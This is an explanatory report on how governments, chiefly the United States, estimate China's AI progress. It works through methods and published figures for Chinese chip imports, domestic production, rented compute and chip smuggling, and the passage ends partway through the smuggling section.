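# Estimating a rival state's AI progress with AI-assisted intelligence

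## What does a government need to know about a rival's AI progress?

Estimating a rival state's AI progress is a branch of technical intelligence, which assesses what foreign laboratories, factories and weapons can do. The estimate covers the rival's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), its means of building them and its uses for them. Governments use the estimate to decide which chips exporters may sell, how much to spend at home and how hard to bargain, and to judge how soon to expect AI-aided attacks on their networks. Most of the public evidence concerns American and allied estimates of China, and much less is public about Chinese estimates of the United States.

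An AI programme is hard to monitor from outside. Builders must flight-test a missile before they trust it, and radar can track the flight. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can run inside a guarded building for months before any outsider hears of it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of US-China competition, argues that the two governments and their companies have no incentive to disclose their progress or constraints. The true state of the competition therefore rarely becomes clear until some event reveals it.

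### Inputs, models and use

An estimate may cover inputs, models or use. Inputs are the chips, electricity, money, researchers and methods a developer needs to build a model. Chips get most of the attention because they supply compute, the computing power for training and running models. Models include both those that are publicly available and those a laboratory keeps to itself. Use is what people do with the models in the armed forces, cyber operations and AI research, where one model may help build the next.

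Inputs such as chips are the easiest to count, but they are an incomplete guide to a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose performance and training efficiency revealed, in JPMorganChase's view, a far narrower gap than many observers had expected. An analyst who compared only stocks of hardware would have put the United States clearly ahead, which was true of the hardware but overstated its lead in models. Two laboratories with the same chips will build different models if one has found a better way of training, and satellite images can't reveal an unpublished training method (an algorithmic secret). Laboratories also seldom reveal how they divide their compute between training new models and serving customers.

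A rival can also gain capability from outside through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a related warning in September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The committee was arguing for countermeasures and put part of its material in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot fully assess the finding. If the finding is correct, Chinese developers can achieve more than a count of their chips suggests, but their released models overstate what they could achieve unaided.

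Chip counts still suggest a rough upper limit on a rival's AI progress. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast data that a competitive frontier model requires. That argument is strongest for the largest training runs and weaker for a laboratory that has found a more efficient method or borrowed someone else's results.

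A good model also does not guarantee a military advantage. The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security publication, contrasted the gap of months between the two countries' models with the years that armed forces need to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, access to operational data and integration with command systems. On this view, the state with the weaker model could lead in military use. Counting a model's customers would also not reveal internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it. A laboratory might, for example, keep its best model to itself to speed up its own research.

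Estimates of the American lead in mid-2026 varied with what the estimator compared. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios, while Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the advantage in quality. The Cipher Brief cited assessments that openly published Chinese models were three to six months behind the best closed American ones, and an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. Comparisons of test scores cover only models that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than the comparisons suggest. American laboratories also hold models back, and outsiders cannot assume that both countries' unreleased models are equally far ahead of their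 public ones.

### Secrets and future outcomes

Some questions about a rival's AI progress have answers that somebody already knows. The managers of a Chinese laboratory know how many chips they run and what their unreleased model scored last week. These are secrets, and spying or patient reading can in principle uncover them. Other questions have no answer yet. Nobody, not even the laboratory's director, knows whether a training run planned for next spring will produce a model that can do a scientist's job. Intelligence analysts often call such questions mysteries, and good collection can only make their probability estimates more accurate.

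Officials tend to ask about existing facts and future developments in the same question. For example, the answer to "Will China lead in AI by 2030?" depends on budgets and chip orders, which are either secret or public, and also on discoveries that no one has made yet.

AI adds a case in between, because a finished model may have abilities that its developer has not found. Finding them takes elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can during a test. A spy who copied all of the developer's documents would learn only what the developer had found out.

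### Kinds of collection

Intelligence services sort their material by how they obtain it. Open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software, draws on publicly or commercially available material such as technical papers, job advertisements and procurement notices. DeepSeek is the standard example. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), observed that the company's significance was being discussed in some open sources months before it became famous in the United States, yet the news still seemed to surprise many policymakers.

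Imagery intelligence comes from satellites and aircraft, which can photograph the cooling plant and electrical substation being built beside a new data centre. Financial intelligence comes from records of payments and other transactions, which might show a trading company in a third country paying for far more servers than its business could need. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, such as messages in which engineers complain that a training run has failed. Human intelligence comes from people, such as an employee who tells a foreign officer how an unreleased model performed. The last two examples are hypothetical, because agencies seldom publish intercepts or name informants. All-source analysis combines every kind of material into one judgement.

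Photographs and payment records mainly help a government estimate inputs to AI development. Released models are open to anyone who can test them. Unreleased models and algorithmic secrets leave few traces, so to learn about them a government depends largely on intercepts and informants, which public researchers don't have.

### Units, ranges and simulations

A country's stock of AI chips includes many products that run at different speeds, so analysts convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak 8-bit computing speed. Eight-bit computing uses low-precision numbers, which suit much AI work. A laboratory with 100,000 chips that each reach 40% of an H100's peak speed has 40,000 H100e. Two stocks with the same H100e figure can differ a good deal in what they can train, because the unit does not account for memory, the speed at which chips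 pass data to one another, software quality or the share of chips that stand idle.

Because outsiders don't know the true number, careful estimators give a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Over many such intervals, an estimator who judges uncertainty well should miss about one time in ten. A single miss is therefore little evidence about their judgment, but missing four times in ten means their ranges are too narrow.

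Most estimates multiply several uncertain numbers, and here a simulation helps. Take an invented case. An analyst thinks that a foreign factory processed 10,000 wafers last year (the silicon discs that chipmakers cut into chips), got 20 working chips from each wafer, and that each chip is worth 0.5 H100e. The central estimate is

10,000 × 20 × 0.5 = 100,000 H100e.

Suppose the 90% interval for each of the three numbers runs from half the central value to double it. Multiplying the three low ends gives 12,500 H100e, and multiplying the three high ends gives 800,000. That range is too wide for a 90% interval if the three errors are independent, since they will rarely all be large and in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each number from its range, multiplies the three, records the product, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 90% of the products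 form the interval, which here would run from about 30,000 to 330,000 H100e if each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Under that assumption, the three factors of 2 combine into a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, in each direction.

The result depends on the quality of the inputs. If one overconfident informant supplied all three numbers, their errors would move together, and the correct interval would widen back towards the extremes. If the country also holds smuggled chips that the analyst never thought of, the result will leave them out however many random draws the analyst runs.

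### Where AI could help

AI tools could help with five steps of this work: finding, translating, counting, combining and forecasting. A language model can search millions of procurement notices for the few that mention a new computing cluster, and translate a Chinese technical paper for an analyst who reads only English. Image-recognition software can count cooling units across thousands of satellite pictures. Combining requires judging whether a customs record, an intercept and a photograph all describe the same building, and how far to believe each of them. Forecasting means estimating the probability of an outcome that nobody yet knows.

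Some of these steps are much easier to check than others. An analyst can recount the cooling units in a photograph within a minute, but nobody can check a forecast for 2030 until that year. Errors also carry over into later steps, so a mistranslated figure can end up in the combined judgement with nothing to mark it as wrong. Searching existing material faster also doesn't help a government recruit an informant inside a laboratory that publishes little.

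### How governments approach the task now

The fullest public statement from American intelligence agencies is the March *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). The agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI and judge that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. They describe China as driving adoption at scale, at home and abroad, with a large talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. They also note that AI lets their own analysts make sense of immense datasets quickly. In the terms used above, their description of China covers inputs and use. The AI section names no Chinese model and gives no figure for the gap between the two countries. Gabbard (2026), presenting the assessment to the Senate as director of national intelligence, mentioned the possibility that China "does completely overtake" the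 United States, but gave no probability.

AI has a larger place in this edition than in those of 2024 and 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The judgement about 2030 already appeared in the 2025 edition, which said China sought to become the most influential AI power by that year. Beijing itself had announced a 2030 target in a 2017 development plan, as JPMorganChase records. The best-known line in the assessment therefore reports a declared aim, and the public text does not estimate how likely China is to achieve it.

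The Trump administration had set the agencies a more specific task the year before. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" with possible national security implications. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated text of the plan from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, sets out who was to take part: the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House science office, and CAISI, the government body that tests AI models. The plan gave related jobs to several of them:

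- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies should regularly compare how far American, competitor and adversary security establishments have adopted AI.
- The Commerce Department should work with intelligence officials to find the places where diversion occurs, meaning the redirection of legally sold chips to barred buyers.
- CAISI should lead assessments of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.

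Together, these tasks cover inputs, models and use. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS doubted that the government was set up to combine them. Chilukuri wrote that the intelligence agencies typically analyze developments abroad while the Commerce Department analyzes those at home, and that the two analyses are rarely brought together. An agency that studies only a rival's progress cannot determine which country is ahead or by how much.

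President Trump gave a firmer instruction in June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, from chips and data to models and applications, and on foreign uses and policies that threaten the United States. The State Department is to share findings with allies as appropriate. The instruction has no deadline, although many other orders in the memorandum have deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

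Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the agencies have done since. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) sorted the plan's 103 recommendations as of late August and found 7 complete, 54 partly implemented, 9 in progress and 33 unverifiable from public information. It counted CAISI's evaluations among the strongest public evidence of work on national security. These covered the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, in a preliminary joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, the cyber abilities of Kimi K3. A government can compare the results of such tests with a developer's own claims. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, claimed that the model performed about as well as the best American models. Froman and McGuire (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, contrasted that claim with the joint assessment. However, the Wilson Center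 found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's findings.

Congress is also considering legislation on the AI tools that analysts use. In July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence and cyber work and require an evaluation of how AI could help manage open-source collection. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) noted that the unclassified text gives no sums. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the Senate's version, which would order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. That bill would also require the director of national intelligence to analyze the risks of an AI technology export at least 90 days before the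 Commerce Department licenses it, which would tie the estimates directly to licensing decisions.

Much less is public about how China watches American laboratories. Chinese scholars follow American policy closely. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of NSPM-11, appeared nineteen days after Trump signed the memorandum. It studies government documents and does not estimate what any laboratory has built. Most of the remaining evidence is indirect and comes from American officials. The U.S. Intelligence Community rates China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government and private-sector networks, but does not single out AI companies. The distillation that the three agencies described in September would also show Chinese companies what American models can do, since a company that questions a model often enough to copy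 its abilities learns what they are. It is not publicly known whether such companies report what they learn to Beijing. Chinese observers can be surprised too. According to JPMorganChase, some in China have called Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with an unusual ability to find software vulnerabilities, a "reverse DeepSeek".

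## How many AI chips has the rival bought and made?

China's AI chips leave a paper trail, because foreign companies sold the country many of them and had to account for the money. The count at any date is a sum:

chips on Chinese soil = legal imports + smuggled imports + domestic production − retired chips.

An analyst might also want other totals. Chips on Chinese soil are what China would still have if foreign suppliers cut it off. Chips that Chinese companies own include any they keep abroad, and chips they can use include those they rent in other countries. The last two totals differ greatly because most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), which tracks only ownership.

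The most detailed public tally of the computing power Chinese companies can use is Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
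| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low estimates to the sum of the four high estimates. If the errors are independent, that range is too wide, and a rough calculation narrows it to between 2.2 and 4 million. The two widest ranges are for smuggling and renting, where nobody publishes accounts.

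### Legal imports

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its AI computing revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. For its chip sales dataset, Epoch AI divides this revenue among products, using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each product's share by an estimated price. One example is the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. Analysts estimate its 2024 sales at about $12 billion. At Epoch's central price of about $12,200, that is roughly 980,000 chips.

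Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check the method. He said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next outside China by October 2025. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The method is less accurate when a company discloses less. For example, Epoch first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, and Amazon then gave a figure of 1.4 million. A Chinese analyst counting American chips can use the same company reports and has less smuggling to account for.

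Customs records are a second way to estimate a rival's chip supply, because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips (joining processor and memory into one unit), so most of the world's supply crosses one border. In October 2026, Epoch AI introduced a dataset of chip imports that combines customs records with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the dataset, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the chips by number. China's shares of compute and of chips imply that its average AI chip has about half the peak speed of the average chip elsewhere.

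A customs form shows the country where a shipment is due to arrive, but not which company will use the chips over the internet or whether someone will later carry them across another border in their luggage. Analysts can also count computing clusters (groups of linked chips), but they find only some of them, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

### Converting chips into H100e

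ChinaTalk's list of legal imports, much of it from Epoch's data, shows how much the conversion matters.

| Chip | Number bought | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 197,789 | 0.32 | 62,363 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,077 | 0.32 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,423 | 1.00 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 0.15 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 0.19 | 582 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,523 |

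An A100 has 32% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so 197,789 of them equal about 62,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). An H20 has only 15%, so 1,495,352 of them equal about 224,000 H100e. China bought more than seven times as many H20s as A100s but got less than four times as much compute from them. Every count is the midpoint of an estimate, so the exact digits come from arithmetic and don't reflect real precision.

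For running models, the H20 is much better than its H100e figure suggests. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle much of the time while it does, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the memory delivers data. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to satisfy the export controls but gave it very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for this work. Counting each H20 as one H100 would put China's capacity from this chip alone at about 1.5 million H100s instead of 224,000. H100e is therefore a fair unit for estimating how large a model China could train, but a poor one for estimating how many copies of a model it could run.

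Epoch AI has begun to measure the second quantity separately. Its Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, also accounts for memory and for communication between chips. Epoch's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Domestic production

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese chipmakers. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within a year as the main source of compute in China, at least by rated speed. Rated speed overstates how useful Huawei's chips are in practice, because its software is less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend AI chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers.

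One way to estimate production is to start from the silicon:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield.

A die is a single piece of patterned silicon, and yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, yield drops exponentially with the area of the die: yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area in square centimetres. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to about 400 in the Ascend 950 of 2026. Epoch thinks it probably did so to improve yield. If D were 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration, yield would rise from 26% to 45%, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer would give about 79 working dies instead of 28, ignoring waste at the edge. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the dies, does not publish D, so an outsider's estimate could easily be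 wrong by a factor of two.

Analysts therefore also use market research and leaks, which disagree. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 700,000, and the US Commerce Department said 200,000. Epoch settled on about 800,000, which it converts into 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. It suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, while Patel and colleagues thought the department's figure was far too low. If Epoch is right, reading that figure as Huawei's total would underestimate the company's output by three quarters.

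Smaller companies can be easier to count. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer listed in Shanghai, disclosed in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch estimated from the revenue that about 7,200 were small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. At 0.26 H100e each, they add just under 29,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how Epoch also calculates the wafers, memory and packaging needed for the chips in its sales data and compares the results with industry estimates of supply.

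### Why memory limits Huawei

An AI chip needs both processor dies and memory, so the scarcer of the two limits output. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Few companies can make HBM in quantity, and the leaders are outside China.

Huawei has had less trouble getting processors than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues report that it obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has since expanded, and they calculated that it could make over a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. China's stock of HBM also came from abroad. Patel and colleagues counted about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung shipped 7 million of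 them in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues also note that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM and the equipment for making it, but not for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. This is decent evidence of what Beijing thought it lacked, although negotiators' requests also depend on what they expect to get.

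Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and builds the figure up from the memory available:

- 750,000 chips with a slower, more ordinary kind of memory
- 430,000 with foreign HBM from the old stockpile or smuggled in during 2025
- 240,000 with HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC
- 80,000 with other smuggled HBM

Only 16% of the chips contain Chinese-made HBM. Huawei's total output comes to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in the same year.

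The first item on that list shows why forecasts based on a bottleneck need caution. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, and that without more foreign memory Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in all. Epoch's later estimate for Chinese HBM is close to theirs, but its estimate of total chips is much higher, mainly because Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 that needs no HBM and assigned it to processing users' prompts, a stage in which slow memory matters less.

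Memory may not remain the tightest limit. Epoch compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total compute is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a total of about 100 times Huawei's. Much more of Huawei's disadvantage would then come from the chips themselves, because SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does.

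### Old chips and the total on Chinese soil

Chips wear out or become too inefficient to be worth their electricity. Epoch puts their typical life at three to six years. ChinaTalk does not subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference so far because most of the stock is new. The A100s, A800s, H800s and MI250Xs in the table above make up about 218,000 H100e. If all of them had already been retired, ChinaTalk's total would fall by only 8%. Smuggled chips may fail sooner than others, since Nvidia does not service them. Retirement will matter more towards 2030, as the many chips bought in 2024 and 2025 age.

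Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1.8 million H100e in China. That is 9% of the 20 million that Epoch had counted worldwide, close to the 10% in Epoch's import data. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch.

### Compute rented abroad

The largest entry in ChinaTalk's tally is the compute that Chinese companies use in other countries, about a million H100e, most of it in Southeast Asia. The biggest unknown is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves the American company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Zakaria gave each known project a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered projects, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. He also asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would say.

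ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use this compute for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader objected that distance is not much of a barrier to training and that China's restrictions on exporting user data are a bigger one. The objection seems right, because the heaviest data transfers in training are between chips in the same building, and the engineers' distance from those chips hardly matters. Rented chips also tend to be newer than those in China, so they may be worth more to a laboratory than their share of the total suggests.

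When ChinaTalk made its estimate, renting was mostly legal. American controls covered chips that physically moved to China and generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips elsewhere. Epoch AI cited this in April 2026 to explain why its smuggling estimate leaves out rented compute. The controls changed on 19 November 2026, when a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

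*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains an American rule on chip exports. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,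 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers if the exporter reports the transaction.

Licence applications and exporters' reports should give the American government information about rented compute that outside researchers have lacked. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer who hides a Chinese parent company would avoid the licence requirement and be left out of the count. If the rule works, it will also make the public estimates out of date, because the million H100e of rented compute will shrink and chips in China will make up most of what Chinese laboratories can use.

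### A check from the demand side

The day after Zakaria's article, his colleague Nick Corvino published an estimate in ChinaTalk based on the work China's chips do. Corvino added up the computing used by chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other applications, and concluded that running them all takes about 237,000 H100e working nonstop. He estimated that chips serving users are busy about 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000.

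For training, he started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised that by half in case DeepSeek had under-reported, and scaled it up to cover about twenty organisations and several other kinds of model. That gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. On his assumptions, a training chip runs about 2,336 hours a year, so training needs about 128,000 H100e. This brings the total to 558,000 H100e.

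That is far below Zakaria's supply-side total of 2.8 million (Corvino's article quotes it as about 2.7 million), but Corvino's last step closes the gap. He assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in operation at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation, and divided 558,000 by 0.2 to get 2.8 million. The result would have been 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, a sensitivity Corvino calls "dire".

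The division also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that stand idle between requests or training runs. On Corvino's own numbers, the compute in use at an average moment is the 237,000 for serving users plus about 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published result.

The two authors did not exchange numbers until both had finished, so neither could adjust their estimate to match the other's. Their methods also use mostly different evidence. But the demand-side calculation can give anything from 1.9 to 5.6 million within its author's own range, so it would have agreed with almost any plausible count of chips. It does support a lower bound, because if Corvino has the workloads about right, China cannot be running them on much less than half a million H100e.

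### Official Chinese totals

China publishes its own figures for what it calls intelligent computing. A reader of ChinaTalk cited a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the total at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. The industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030 (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*).

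Converting these totals into H100e requires knowing the length of the numbers used in the calculations, which the quoted figures do not specify. A chip does more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. An H100 peaks at about 2 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and about 1 with 16-bit numbers, so the total for 2025 is about 800,000 H100e if officials count 8-bit operations and about 1.6 million if they count 16-bit ones. The higher figure is near ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips on Chinese soil, which may be a coincidence. An official total might leave out smuggled chips, whose owners have reason not to declare them, or include data centres that local governments have announced but not yet filled. Beijing has not published the number format or a list of what it counts, but its totals can still show how fast China says its capacity is growing, provided the definition stays the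 same from year to year.

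## How many chips has the rival obtained by smuggling?

The United States has barred sales of the most capable chips to China since October 2022, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. Analysts estimate how many have been smuggled in by starting with evidence from indictments, press investigations, advertisements and customs figures, then estimating how much of the trade remains hidden. The most detailed public attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would be a useful addition to China's AI compute at the low end of that range and most of the country's total at the high end.

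### How the chips travel

One order from 2024 shows a common method. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* reported that an electric appliance company in eastern China wanted 300 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s, for $120 million. The company went to a chip broker in Malaysia instead of an authorised distributor. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025), retells the rest of the case. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to fool any Nvidia inspectors. The chips left for China some weeks later.

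Two later cases are far larger, and both were still allegations when Epoch published its model. In one, American prosecutors indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a pass-through company that forwarded most of them to China. The prosecutors also allege that the company had no room for the quantities it bought. The only shipments to China they put a figure on are $510 million of servers in April and May 2025. Epoch converts the full $2.5 billion into 141,000 H100e. The $510 million alone would be about 29,000.

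The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch lists the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled and estimates their computing power at 111,000 H100e. Chips in a warehouse, or in a building that Nvidia did not visit, would also explain the gap. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips, and denied having cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian arm (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country.

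### From known cases to a total

Epoch's list of diversion has twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost nine tenths of that. To get from the list to a total, an analyst has to remove false or exaggerated allegations and then allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is genuine ÷ detection rate.

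The detection rate is the share of all smuggled chips that has come to light. Suppose that 240,000 of the 282,000 H100e are genuine.

| Detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,400,000 |
| 25% | 960,000 |
| 60% | 400,000 |
| 80% | 300,000 |

Every row uses the same evidence. The total is most sensitive to the rate when the rate is low. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% lowers the total by 1.2 million H100e, compared with about 43,000 for an increase from 70% to 80%.

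Epoch could not tell from the known cases what share of chip smuggling is detected, so it used studies of other crimes, which suggest detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because drug shipments have to be caught in transit, while investigators who catch a repeat chip smuggler can often reconstruct earlier deals.

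Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The footnote probably describes the model, because the model's median of 24.5% is the midpoint of 10% and 60% on a logarithmic scale (√(0.10 × 0.60) = 0.245). Using 60% instead of 80% changes only the low end of the total, raising it from 300,000 to 400,000 in the example above.

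Epoch's median for the diversion side is about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This is lower than the 960,000 obtained by dividing 240,000 by 25%, mainly because Epoch discounts the two big cases. It counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, then takes off roughly another fifth for inaccurate reporting. At the midpoints of those ranges, about 153,000 H100e remain, and dividing by 24.5% gives about 620,000. Epoch's median can differ from this figure because its simulation draws from the whole of each range.

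The method is also very sensitive to single discoveries. Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the list would hold about 30,000 H100e, and a 25% detection rate would put the total at 120,000. A third case as large as Supermicro's would add more than half a million to the total if the analyst left the detection rate unchanged. That would be at least partly a mistake, because uncovering an old scheme does not change how many chips smugglers moved. The analyst should also raise the detection rate, but would again have to guess by how much.

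Ecologists estimate what share of animals a search detects by comparing its results with those of a second, independent search. Suppose prosecutors found 10 smuggling schemes, journalists found 12, and 4 were on both lists. The journalists then found 40% of the prosecutors' schemes, and if they found the same share of all schemes, there were about 30 in total. But these searches are not independent, because journalists and prosecutors read about schemes in each other's work. The overlap is also hard to measure. Epoch could not establish how many of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in mid-2025 were also part of the Supermicro case.

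### The market inside China

Selling these chips is not illegal within China, so dealers advertise them and analysts can count the dealers. This gives a separate route to the same total:

smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips per vendor.

In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had found more than 70 distributors and spoken to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist drew on such reports and their own searches to assume that between 38 and 150 vendors each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors selling 1,570 chips each a year, or roughly 118,000 chips in 2024. Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips for the year, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million.

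Epoch AI took over these ranges for 2024 and made two changes for 2025:

- It widened the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports gave a number that year.
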